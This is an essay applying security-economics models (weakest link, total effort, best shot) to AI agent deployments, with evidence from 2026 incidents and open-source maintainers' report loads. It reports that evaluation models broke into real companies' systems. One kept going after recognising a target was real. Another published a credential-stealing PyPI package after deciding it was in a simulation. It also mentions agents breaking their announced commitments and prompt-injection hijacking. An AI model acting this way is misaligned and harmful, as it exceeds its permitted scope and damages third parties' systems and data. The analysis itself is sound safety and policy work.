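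They found no credible effect of group size between 6 and 20 players, but that estimate pools all six games, so it does not show whether the weakest-link game is harder for larger groups. Models that chose more effort in the weakest-link game went on to produce more accurate scientific reports as a team, but the reports were less complete and lower in quality.

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a smaller set of models more closely. Five agents each chose an effort from 0 to 5 and earned three times the group's lowest effort minus twice their own. In each of ten rounds, they planned privately, announced an intended effort in turn, and then made a choice that could differ from the announcement. The best possible result for the group was 5 per agent per round.

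Five agents running Claude Opus 4.6 earned 5.00 in every round of all 20 trials and never broke an announcement. Five running Llama-4-Maverick averaged 2.44, and five running GPT-5.2 averaged 0.62. The rules and payoffs were the same for all three groups, so the models differed only in how they chose among equilibria. The GPT agents became more honest, breaking 57% of their announcements in the first round and 11% in the last, but their average payoff rose only from 0.38 to 0.64, because a group that honestly announces low effort still earns little.

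In mixed groups, a minority of agents can matter a lot. A single GPT agent among four Claude agents averaged 3.79 when it announced first and 4.76 when it announced last. With two GPT agents and three Claude agents, the GPT agents averaged 0.48 and the Claude agents 0.62. If each GPT agent had only added its own chance of a low choice, the second would have lowered the averages far less. Low effort in one round probably made the agents expect it in the next, although the experiment was not designed to test that.

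The Claude and GPT agents in each of these groups earned nearly the same amount. This is typical of the weakest-link rule, under which a careless member gains little at the others' expense and mostly lowers everyone's earnings, including its own.

### When one failure is enough

People often use "weakest link" for a harm that any one of many deployers could cause. In a strict weakest-link model, safety depends only on the least careful deployer, so a second, equally careless deployer makes no difference. But if a single failure is enough to cause the harm, every deployer adds some risk, and 100 careless deployers are much worse than one.

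Suppose deployer i has a probability qᵢ of causing an incident within a year and that incidents are independent. The group gets through the year without one only if every deployer does, so the probability of at least one incident is

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ).

If 9,900 careful deployers each have a yearly incident risk of 0.00001, and 100 careless ones each have a risk of 0.01, the probability that no careful deployer has an incident that year is about 0.906, and the probability that no careless one does is about 0.366. The product is 0.33, so the chance of at least one incident within the year is about 67%.

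The expected number of incidents is the sum of the deployers' individual risks. The careful deployers contribute 9,900 × 0.00001 = 0.099, and the careless ones contribute 100 × 0.01 = 1. The careless 1% therefore cause about 91% of expected incidents.

The sum also determines how soon the first incident is likely to come. If each deployer's risk stays constant, the mean wait in years is one divided by the sum of the yearly rates. The next table keeps the number of deployers at 10,000 and varies how many are careless.

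| Careless deployers | Expected incidents per year | Share caused by the careless | Chance of at least one within a year | Mean wait for the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0% | 9.5% | 10 years |
| 1 | 0.11 | 9% | 10.4% | 9.1 years |
| 10 | 0.20 | 50% | 18% | 5.0 years |
| 100 | 1.10 | 91% | 67% | 0.9 years |

Under a strict minimum, the last three rows would be equally safe. Here, the first careless deployer barely changes the expected date of the first incident, but 100 of them bring it forward by about nine years. For a harm that cannot be undone, such as the release of private data, that leaves about nine fewer years to build defences.

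The rule is a weighted sum in which careless deployers get most of the weight. Halving the risk of all 9,900 careful deployers would prevent about as many incidents as raising five careless ones to the careful standard. The careful deployers' precautions still have some value, which they would not have under a strict minimum.

The average level of care can hide all of this. If a deployer with care x has a risk of e^(−x), the careful deployers have care of 11.5 and the careless ones 4.6. Adding the 100 careless deployers lowers the average only from 11.5 to 11.4. Since care varies so widely among real deployers, even a reliable estimate of the average would be a poor guide to a harm of this kind.

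Independence is a strong assumption, because many deployers run the same model and may share its flaws. In the extreme case where the 100 careless deployers all fail together or not at all, the expected number of incidents stays at 1.1 a year, but the chance of having any falls from 67% to about 10% because incidents come in much larger batches.

The one-failure rule also gives small groups weaker incentives than the strict minimum does. Suppose the ordering system stays up only if A, B and C all avoid a failure, so its probability of operating safely is the product of their separate probabilities. A's care then helps only when neither B nor C fails. With only A and B, the system would operate safely with a probability of 0.74 in equilibrium. When C joins, its unreliability reduces the benefit of A's and B's care, so they take less care, which in turn reduces the benefit of C's care.

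No equilibrium with any safety remains. In such an equilibrium each deployer's odds of failing, qᵢ/(1 − qᵢ), would have to equal cᵢ/P, where P is the probability that the whole system operates safely. Combining the three conditions gives

P³ − 0.25P² + 0.135P + 0.005 = 0,

which has no positive solution. Yet the social optimum for the three has a safety of about 0.73. The collapse depends on C's high cost, and it requires that the deployers themselves bear the loss. Where strangers bear it, as in many break-ins, one deployer's carelessness has little effect on another's incentives.

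Whether the minimum or the product is the better formula depends on how failures happen. An attacker who wants to enter one shared system and can try every way in will use the easiest, so the minimum describes this case well. Grossklags and colleagues give the example of a company's network perimeter, where one weak password or one infected computer lets an intruder reach the rest. Agents' credentials to a shared system can have the same effect. The product is better if the failures are accidents at separate firms, or if there are too few attackers to reach every weak deployer.

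### Breaches from a leading laboratory

Break-ins by agents are a natural test of the weakest-link model, because one deployment can cause them however careful everyone else is. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, gives a well-documented example. Anthropic had searched its records after OpenAI disclosed that models under test had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. It found 141,006 evaluation runs in which its models could have obtained internet access. In six of them, the models had broken into outside systems, which belonged to three organisations in total.

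The runs were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt said that the models had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment. Neither company noticed until the review, and the two victims that Anthropic had managed to contact had not detected anything either. The earliest incident dates from April.

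In four of the six runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated target, found the real company instead and attacked it. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. In another run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was unconnected to the exercise.

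The models needed no advanced hacking. They exploited weak passwords and pages that required no login, and used other well-known techniques. Careful victims might therefore have escaped, but a strict minimum over deployers leaves out victims' precautions. The one-failure formula fits well for the question of whether a break-in would happen somewhere, because other laboratories could not have prevented these six runs even by isolating their own tests perfectly.

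The case is harder to reconcile with the theory's account of which party is least careful. In the three-deployer example, that is C, a small shop that finds care expensive. Anthropic is much more like A, with security staff and a strong interest in avoiding such an event. It failed because it misunderstood how a partner had configured some machines, not because it weighed costs and benefits and chose that configuration. A model in which deployers choose how careful to be can explain low spending on checks, but it does not predict which well-funded firm will misunderstand a supplier's setup.

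To measure what the models could do, Anthropic deliberately ran them without the misuse filters and monitoring it applies to its public products. It believes those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. It also lists checks that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including testing every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time. A company can therefore be careful with its public products and careless in a test environment, so it is better to assign the risk qᵢ to each deployment than to each firm.

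That risk also depends on what the agent can do and how often it runs. A hobbyist's email assistant may have fewer precautions around it than Anthropic's tests did, but nobody has told it to attack a network. Breaches occurred in only about one of every 23,500 runs that Anthropic reviewed. If runs were independent, a laboratory that made 1,000 runs at that rate would have had about a 4% chance of any breach. Independence is doubtful because four of the six runs with breaches used the same scenario, but the number of runs clearly mattered.

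Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as intended. This is the company's assessment of its own conduct, and it was still discussing an outside review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, when it published the account. The description fits the research model, which stopped, better than Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising a real target, but either kind of failure would have been enough for a model to reach people's data.

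### A poisoned software package

The sixth run turned into an attack on the software supply chain, the shared components that programmers use to build their products. Much Python software relies on packages from PyPI, a public registry that accepts uploads from almost anyone. An agent that publishes a malicious package there can harm people who have never dealt with its deployer.

Claude Mythos 5 was attacking a fictional company when it found instructions for new employees to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. The model reasoned that the company's machines would install anything published under that name, so it wrote a malicious package and set about uploading it. It needed an email address to register with PyPI, and a phone number to get an email address. After failing to get money for a phone number, it found an email provider that did not require one.

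The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them for malware. The hidden code sent the company's credentials to a collection point, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package would be unacceptable if the internet were real. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026.

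Other publishers' care with their own packages did not affect whether this one appeared, so one failure was again enough. But the amount of harm depended on other parties. PyPI's automatic checks removed the package, and only systems that ran it were harmed. According to Anthropic, the security company's scanner probably treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. A strict weakest-link model would not capture these differences because it assumes that everyone suffers the same loss.

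The agent was pursuing the task its evaluators had set, and no attacker had hijacked it. A prompt injection could lead a coding agent to do similar damage if its deployer had let it publish software without human approval. An agent with the credentials for an established package would not need to register an account or invent a package name, and its malicious version could reach every project that installs the package's updates automatically. The deployer's decision would then put all of those projects at risk, however carefully they ran their own agents.

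## Total effort: harms set by the care of all deployers together

Some harms build up from the behaviour of many deployers, none of whom does much damage alone. A single machine-written bug report may take the maintainers of a free program an afternoon, while several hundred a year can crowd out their other work. The usual model for such harms is the total-effort rule, F = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, where F is the overall level of safety and each x is one deployer's care. A unit of care adds the same amount of safety whichever deployer supplies it.

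### Why one deployer supplies all the care

Deployer i chooses its care to maximise vᵢP(F) − cᵢxᵢ. It adds care as long as another unit is worth more than it costs, so it stops when vᵢP′(F) = cᵢ. With P(F) = 1 − e^(−F), that happens when F reaches ln(vᵢ/cᵢ), which is x̄ᵢ, the care it would take alone. But F now includes everyone else's care. If the others together supply X, deployer i's best response is

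max(0, x̄ᵢ − X).

It tops the total up to its own target, and contributes nothing if the others have already reached that target.

The targets are 3.00 for A, 1.61 for B and 0.69 for C. In the only equilibrium, A supplies 3.00 and the other two supply nothing. At that total, another unit of care is worth 0.05 to each firm, which equals A's cost but is far below B's (0.2) and C's (0.5). Varian concludes that the party with the highest benefit-cost ratio determines the system's reliability, and the others free ride on that party's effort.

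The social optimum counts the value of care to all three firms, which totals 3. Firm A again supplies all the care because it has the lowest unit cost, but its level of care should now be ln(3/0.05) = 4.09.

| | Each acts as if alone | Equilibrium | Social optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care from A | 3.00 | 3.00 | 4.09 |
| Care from B | 1.61 | 0 | 0 |
| Care from C | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of safe operation | 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.983 |
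| Total cost of care | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Total payoff | 2.17 | 2.70 | 2.75 |

The system fails one time in 20 in equilibrium and one time in 60 at the optimum. Moving to the optimum would lower A's payoff by about 0.02 and raise B's and C's by about 0.03 each, so B and C could pay A to do more. Free riding is still better for the group than the outcome in the first column, where B and C spend heavily on care that adds little to A's.

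In this example, the firm that supplies the care is the one that can do so at the lowest cost, but that is partly luck. Suppose a bank joins. It values safe operation at 10 and pays 0.25 per unit of care, so its benefit-cost ratio is 40, twice A's. The bank therefore supplies all the care, spending 0.92 on what A could have supplied for 0.18.

The order of decisions also matters, and under total effort it can reduce safety. Suppose only A and B are involved and A commits first. A's payoff is 0.8002 if it supplies 3.00, and 0.8000 if it supplies nothing and B supplies 1.61. A is almost indifferent. If its unit cost were 0.06, it would leave the work to B, and safety would fall from 0.94 to 0.80. Firms could gain under the weakest-link rule by publishing their settings before their partners decided, but under total effort, a firm that publicly commits to doing nothing may shift the work to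 a partner that will do less of it. Varian therefore advises having the party with the lower benefit-cost ratio move first.

The extreme result, in which one firm supplies all the care, depends on each unit of care costing the same. In practice the first precautions are often cheap and later ones expensive. If care costs cᵢxᵢ²/2 instead of cᵢxᵢ, firms still free ride, but each contributes in proportion to its benefit-cost ratio. A then supplies 74% of the care, B 19% and C 7%, and safety is 0.91.

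A group that relies on A is in trouble if A leaves. Azouvi and Hicks's *Decentralisation Conscious Players And System Reliability* proposes a variant for systems such as cryptocurrencies, whose users want to avoid depending on one party. It divides the sum of all contributions by the largest one, which gives 1 when A does everything and 3 when three firms contribute equally. This measures how widely a group spreads its care but not how much care it takes, because doubling every contribution leaves the result unchanged.

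### Sum or average

Under Varian's sum, adding a deployer cannot reduce safety. In the weakest-link example, adding D, whose unit cost is 0.9, lowered safety in the best equilibrium to 0.10. Here D would take no care, and safety would stay at 0.95. A newcomer with a lower unit cost than A's would raise it. If all deployers are identical, total care in equilibrium stays the same as the group grows, but the optimal total rises because more deployers benefit.

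Grossklags and colleagues use the average instead. In *Secure or Insure?*, the group's protection is the sum of all N players' protection levels divided by N. An attack arrives with probability p and causes a loss L, and full protection costs b. One player's full protection lowers its own expected loss by only pL/N, so it protects only if

pL > bN.

A planner also counts what the other players gain. The reductions in loss across all N players add up to pL, so the planner would have everyone protect whenever pL > b. Neither condition includes self-insurance, such as backups.

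Suppose that the expected loss pL is 10 and that protection costs 1.

| Number of deployers | Own gain from protecting | Gain to the whole group | Do deployers protect? | Each one's cost in equilibrium | Each one's cost under a planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.33 | 10 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1.11 | 10 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.91 | 10 | No | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 10 | No | 10 | 1 |

With exactly ten deployers, each is indifferent between protecting itself and not. With more than ten, every deployer saves 1 on protection and loses 10 to attacks. Each is still acting in its own interest, since a firm that protected itself in a group of 100 would pay 1 to reduce its own loss by 0.10.

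*Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) shows that players with different costs and risks face the same problem. Player i protects only if its cost bᵢ is below pᵢLᵢ/N. In a large group, one player's change of policy barely moves the average, so the others have little reason to respond. A firm that takes more care to set an example will probably not get others to follow.

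For a group of fixed size, the average is the sum divided by a constant, but the two versions differ when the group grows. The sum suits cases in which many people protect one fixed thing. Azouvi and Hicks give the example of testing a program for vulnerabilities, where an extra tester adds effort without adding code to check.

A new deployer, by contrast, brings new agents that also need protecting. Its care mostly covers its own agents, and A cannot sandbox C's agent, however easy care is for A. Grossklags and colleagues suggest that the average matters when an attacker has to compromise most of a network's machines one by one, for instance to collect a building plan spread across them. Someone trying to take over a large share of a group's agents faces much the same task. The average is therefore the better starting point for most agent deployments, but it doesn't account for the number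 of agents. With the same average care, 100,000 agents can do far more harm than 100.

### Total care and total use

A simple formula separates the two. Let uᵢ be deployer i's use, such as the number of reports its agent sends in a month, and let eᵢ be the share of the potential harm that its care prevents. If the harms simply add up, the total is

H = u₁(1 − e₁) + … + uₙ(1 − eₙ) = U(1 − ē),

where U is total use and ē is average care, weighted by use.

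For instance, 1,000 agents that each send ten reports a month, with care of 0.9, produce 1,000 bad reports. If the number of agents doubles and average care stays the same, the number of bad reports doubles. Average care would have to rise from 0.9 to 0.95 to keep the number at 1,000. Even a deployer that is more careful than average adds some harm when it joins, which cannot happen under Varian's sum.

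Under this weighting, a deployer responsible for half of all use has as much influence on H as all the others combined. Anthropic's finding that about 80% of its customers' agent actions came with some safeguard is therefore closer to the right input for this formula than the percentage of deployers who use safeguards would be.

Total harm is not always a simple sum. Harms may be correlated, as when many trading agents sell at once, or the people who deal with them may have limited capacity. A team that can handle 30 reports a month keeps up with 27, but at 33 its backlog grows by three every month. A small change in use or care can therefore have a large effect near capacity but has little effect well below it.

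### Reports sent to open-source maintainers

The most useful evidence on total use comes from the maintainers of open-source software. One example is curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet that has billions of installations. During 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, complained of a flood of "AI slop", worthless machine-written reports of security flaws. The project stopped paying for security reports at the end of January 2026.

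Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that the junk reports had gone by April. About 15% to 16% of reports turned out to be real vulnerabilities, matching or exceeding the 2024 level, before the flood. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. In a May post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg put the rate at four to five times that of 2024, or more than one report a day.

Between 2024 and spring 2026, use grew while care seems to have changed little. If roughly 15% of reports were valid in both periods and the volume rose four- to fivefold, the number of reports that were not vulnerabilities also rose four- to fivefold. The confirmed share is a rough measure of care, though, and more of the unconfirmed reports in 2026 pointed to ordinary bugs worth fixing.

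In the October slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) says that each issue takes hours to days to handle and that higher-quality reports take longer. A fabricated crash is often easier to dismiss than a real bug that may or may not be dangerous.

OpenSSL, which supplies encryption for much of the internet, has had a similar increase. Its security address received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and as many as 70 a month by August 2026, according to *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, an Infosecurity Magazine article written from inside the project. A little over 400 vulnerability reports in 12 months led to 43 published vulnerabilities. The other reports took about as much expert attention, and sometimes more, because it is often harder to prove that a flaw can't be exploited than to prove that it can.

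Deployers' care may not have caused the improvement in report quality at curl. The project had stopped paying for reports, which removed a reason to send guesses. AI models also improved. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* quotes Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation, who dates the change to spring 2026, when Anthropic gave selected users access to Claude Mythos Preview. A better model can raise the quality of reports even if the people running it check no more than before. Quality did not improve everywhere, however. Google stopped accepting submissions to its open-source reward programme from 1 October 2026 after a rise in invalid reports, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*.

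Many of these reports are also valuable, because each fix protects curl's users. In April Stenberg expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities during the year, and by November it had confirmed 81. The harm is the maintainers' lost time, the delays to other work, and the period when attackers can find the same flaws with the same tools.

The senders' incentives are weaker than in Varian's model, where all parties gain if the system works. Someone who sends curl a hundred guesses in the hope of a payment loses almost nothing when the maintainers waste a week on them. With v close to zero, the sender takes no care under either the sum or the average. Maintainers can try to penalize carelessness, but LWN, a news site covering free software, reports that banned users could open new accounts the next day. Asking senders to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports, then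 people stopped admitting to it.

The project then tried to cut use directly by accepting no vulnerability reports in July 2026. According to Stenberg (2026), the maintainers felt relief within days and went back to reviewing proposed features and improving the documentation. Only one report reached him by private email, and he ignored it. The pause shows how strongly the maintainers' workload depended on the number of reports, but a pause also blocks good reports along with bad ones. Later in the year, one report revealed a flaw so serious that the project moved curl's next release forward by a few weeks.

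### Code written with AI

Maintainers also have to review the code that contributors propose. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports the results of a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. Respondents estimated that about one in four proposed changes was low quality or AI-generated, rising to almost a third in projects with more than 50 contributors. This category is a poor measure of carelessness because it includes good code written by AI.

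Six in ten contributors said they check AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before submitting it. They have a reason to exaggerate, but the review queue could grow even if their answers are accurate. Respondents who use AI estimated that it saves them about half their coding time and over 40% of their reviewing time. If contributors spent all the saved time writing more code, they would produce about twice as much, while a 40% saving would let reviewers handle only about 1.7 times as much.

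Open-source projects often lack the money for extra reviewers. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, relays a warning from writers for the ACM, an association of computer scientists, that coding tools add review work while many projects have no reliable funding for upkeep. Firms that depend on a project can free ride in a second way here, because they benefit from its maintainers' work whether or not they help pay for it.

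### Whether a few heavy users cause most of the load

If a few senders submit most of the reports, asking thousands of others to be more careful will do little. Suppose 95 people each send a project one report a month and five people each send 50. Those five send 250 of the 345 reports, or 72%.

Some senders deliver very large batches. On 5 November 2026 curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects for security flaws. That is more than six weeks' worth at one report a day. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four. The project had signed up for the scan, and Stenberg thought others would probably have reported the same flaws anyway. He spread the reports over several days to spare his team.

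Earlier batches came from individuals. An engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week in June 2026 on curl's code, presumably with OpenAI's models, and produced 22 issues. As of Stenberg's weekly email of 12 June 2026, the project was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability. In his weekly email of 19 September 2025, Stenberg credited most of that week's accurate, detailed reports to a single researcher, Joshua Rogers.

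These cases show that one sender can dominate a week, but they don't establish whether a few senders dominate over a year. None of these sources counts curl's reports by sender, and people who open new accounts would distort such a count. The Linux kernel's reports appear to come from a larger group. In May 2026 its founder, Linus Torvalds, called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different researchers were finding the same flaws with the same AI tools. Each researcher may have checked their report carefully, but they sent duplicates because none of them could see what the others had sent.

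Large senders are at least easier to work with than a crowd. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects, an average of 16 or 17 each. Even 2,000 raw findings would have meant more than 300 per project. The companies took the kind of care that matters to maintainers by checking the findings before sending them.

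### Web traffic, fraud and agents open to hijacking

Automated traffic to public websites follows a similar formula. An agent that opens 20 pages to answer a question is no burden to a large site, but a million such questions a day produce 20 million page requests. Deployers can reduce the requests per question by storing pages for reuse or by limiting how many their agents open. How much the average deployer's restraint matters again depends on who sends the traffic. If a few companies that copy whole sites make most of the requests, their settings determine the load, and restraint by people running personal assistants hardly reduces it.

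Losses from mass fraud also add up, but most of this harm does not follow a total-effort rule over deployers. A criminal who runs agents to write deceptive messages intends the harm and will not take care to prevent it. If honest deployers took more precautions, the criminal's own agents would still send as many messages. Honest deployers' care matters only where the criminal hijacks their agents or tricks those agents into paying. Potential victims can also reduce fraud by taking care, which makes it less profitable.

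The number of agents available for hijacking fits the total-effort rule better. Each owner who secures an agent removes one from the pool, whatever the others do. If hijackers use the agents to flood a target with traffic, the possible damage grows roughly in proportion to the size of the pool.

The OpenClaw counts show why care and use are hard to separate in practice. Censys' October 2026 count of exposed control panels was about two and a half times its January count. Owners may have become less careful, but the count would have risen just as much if the share of owners who exposed their panels had halved while installations grew fivefold. We can't rule out either explanation without a count of all installations, including those that scanners cannot see.

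### A test for the rule

If average care falls and a harm does not change, the harm is not total-effort. The test has to hold use constant, since a fall in use could hide the effect. Under a strict weakest-link rule, careful deployers can take less care without affecting the harm, as long as they stay more careful than the least careful deployer. Under the best-shot rule, everyone except the most careful deployer can take less care without affecting it. Under total effort, any of these cuts should make the harm worse.

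A total-effort harm could appear not to fit the model for two reasons. First, deployers may compensate for each other. If B cuts its care by 0.5 and A adds 0.5, the total stays the same, and so should the harm, because it depends on the whole group's care after everyone has responded. Second, an attacker may have more agents available than it needs. If a criminal wants 5,000 hijacked agents and can choose from 50,000, shrinking the pool to 30,000 may not change the harm, but shrinking it to 3,000 would.

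A platform that passes reports to maintainers could run the test directly. It could drop a required human check for a random half of its senders, keep the same limit on how many reports each may send, and compare how many hours maintainers spend on each group. The accounts from curl and OpenSSL suggest that the result would depend on the type of check. Stopping bad reports from going out saves maintainers hours of work, but a check that only makes reports more detailed may save them no time, and relaxing it could even reduce the time they spend.

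## Best shot: protection that one party can supply for everyone

The maintainers of a program need to hear about a flaw only once. After they fix it, a second report adds no protection. This kind of protection follows the best-shot rule, F = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), where the group's safety, F, depends only on the effort of its most careful member.

### One provider is enough

Any care below the highest level in the group is wasted. If A's care level is 3.00 and B's is 1.61, B could stop taking care without making the system less safe. At the social optimum, therefore, only the firm with the lowest unit cost takes care. Among A, B and C, that firm is A, which supplies 4.09, the same as under total effort.

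When a partner takes too little care, a firm under total effort can simply add what is missing from the partner's contribution, but under best shot it has to provide the full, higher level of protection itself.

Write M for the highest level of care among the others, and let each firm value safety at 1. Deployer i can do nothing and enjoy a safety of 1 − e^(−M). Or it can take the care it would choose alone, ln(1/cᵢ), which gives a safety of 1 − cᵢ and costs cᵢ ln(1/cᵢ). It free rides whenever

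1 − e^(−M) ≥ 1 − cᵢ − cᵢ ln(1/cᵢ).

For B, whose unit cost is 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.48. B would provide a safety of 0.80 for itself, but it will accept 0.48 if another party provides it.

### Two published claims about the equilibrium

Varian treats best shot as equivalent to total effort, so in his analysis only the party with the highest benefit-cost ratio contributes. The two rules do have the same social optimum, and the outcome he describes is always an equilibrium under best shot, but it may not be the only one.

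If two firms have unit costs of 0.20 and 0.25 and only the higher-cost firm protects the system, it chooses a care level of ln(1/0.25) = 1.39, and safety is 0.75. The lower-cost firm gets the full 0.75 without spending anything. Spending 0.32 would raise safety to 0.80 but leave it with 0.48, so it does nothing. The higher-cost firm keeps protecting the system because safety would fall to zero if it stopped.

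| | Cheaper firm protects | Costlier firm protects | Social optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care taken by the protector | 1.61 | 1.39 | 2.30 |
| Probability of safe operation | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Payoff of the cheaper firm | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Payoff of the costlier firm | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Total payoff | 1.28 | 1.15 | 1.34 |

Under total effort, the middle arrangement would not last. The firm with the lower cost of care could spend about 0.045 to add 0.22 units of care and gain 0.05. The other firm would then cut back, and the lower-cost firm would make up the difference until it supplied all the care.

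The second equilibrium exists even when the firms' costs are far apart. If one firm's unit cost is 0.20, the other's can be as high as 0.52. Without A, B and C could therefore settle on C, the small shop, as the sole protector, with a safety of 0.50 instead of 0.80. With A in the group, A has to be the sole protector, although it is almost indifferent between doing the work and relying on B. Which firm provides the protection may depend on history. A firm that has always looked after a shared tool will struggle to hand over the job if the others know it won't let the tool fail.

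Grossklags and colleagues model players who all face the same costs, and conclude that the best-shot game has no equilibrium with protection. If everyone protects, each player would save money by stopping, and if nobody does, each would gain by starting. Players who move at the same time would therefore oscillate endlessly between protecting and not protecting.

This argument works only if all players make the same choice. Suppose the expected loss is 10 and protection costs 1, as in the total-effort example, and self-insurance is too expensive to consider. If exactly one player protects, that player pays 1 and would lose 10 by stopping. Each of the others pays nothing and would waste 1 by joining in. Nobody gains by changing, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and a group of n players has n such equilibria, one for each possible protector.

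Grossklags and colleagues have a social planner choose this same arrangement, and they find it surprising that the planner would choose something players would not. In this example, though, the planner only has to name the protector, who has no reason to refuse. The planner must compel or pay someone when protection costs more than any one member stands to lose. If protection cost 30, no member would buy it to avoid a loss of 10, although 100 members would together lose 1,000.

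The oscillation does point to a real difficulty in settling which of several identical players should protect. In another equilibrium, each player protects with the same probability. Players are then indifferent between protecting and waiting, so the chance that all the others stay idle must equal the cost of protection divided by the loss, which is 1/10. The chance that nobody protects rises with the size of the group, from 1% with two players to almost 10% with 100. With 100 players, there is also a 67% chance that two or more protect and duplicate each other's work.

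### Protections for agents that work this way

One example from Grossklags and colleagues is a network built to resist censorship, where a document stays available as long as one computer that holds it survives. Similarly, if any firm in the shared ordering system keeps an intact, recent copy of the records, the group can recover after an agent deletes the original.

Repairs to shared software also fit, since one good patch serves everyone who uses the program. Searching for flaws is harder to classify. If each searcher independently finds a given flaw with probability 1 − e^(−xᵢ), the chance that at least one of them finds it is

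1 − e^(−(x₁ + … + xₙ)),

which is the total-effort rule. But if all the searchers use the same AI model, and that model either notices the flaw or misses it, extra searchers add little and the search is closer to best shot. The duplicate reports that reached the Linux kernel's security list suggest that this is common.

A developer can protect many deployers at once by training its model to resist prompt injection. If the model runs on the developer's servers, C's agent gets the improvement without C installing anything. The developer can also watch for misuse across all its accounts, which no single deployer or victim can do.

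Registries that distribute packages and extensions for agents are another example of best-shot protection. When PyPI removed the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 had published, nobody else needed to block it. But 15 systems had already run it within about an hour. At that rate, about 360 systems would have run it in a day, although the rate might have fallen once automatic scanners had finished scanning it.

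### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to find and fix flaws in widely used software before attackers had equally capable models. It gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model. At the launch, Anthropic warned that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people not committed to using them safely. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join, and estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people.

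A flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, shows why central protection is attractive in such cases. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found a way to forge certificates that would let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked legitimate to visitors. wolfSSL's maintainers have since patched the flaw. Without the patch, device owners could have done little to protect themselves, however carefully they configured their devices.

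The project produced two sets of results. Partners searched their own software and reported more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Anthropic separately scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, which produced 23,019 candidate flaws of all severities and led to 97 patches. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* mistakenly attributes the partners' 10,000 flaws to the open-source projects and compares them with the 97 patches.

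Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard for the open-source scan. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the dashboard's figures for May. *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity) separates the reports that people had checked from those that Anthropic sent unchecked at the maintainers' request.

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
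|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers after human review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without that review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of all reported | 6% | 12% |

By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates and judged 94.2% to be real. Their reviews are better evidence than the model's own judgement, even though Anthropic hired them. But the reviews cover only a sixth of the candidates, and in May the firms had concentrated on flaws that the model rated serious. They confirmed that rating for 62.4% of those they checked.

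Outsiders can check much less of what the partners found. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports Anthropic's claim that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. The figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details behind its claims. Anthropic's reason is that publishing a flaw before users have the patch would put them at risk. Withholding such details is standard industry practice, but it means readers can't yet verify the largest numbers.

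The number of fixes is also disputed. The dashboard shows 629, but VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixed flaws in the ledger, the itemised list that accompanies the dashboard, and only 15 new ones since September. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, repeats the 217 and notes that Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment. In June, the ledger showed 27 fixes when the dashboard had reported 97, so the ledger has lagged from the start and 217 is probably too low. VulnCheck has an interest in the subject because it sells data on software flaws, but anyone can repeat its count.

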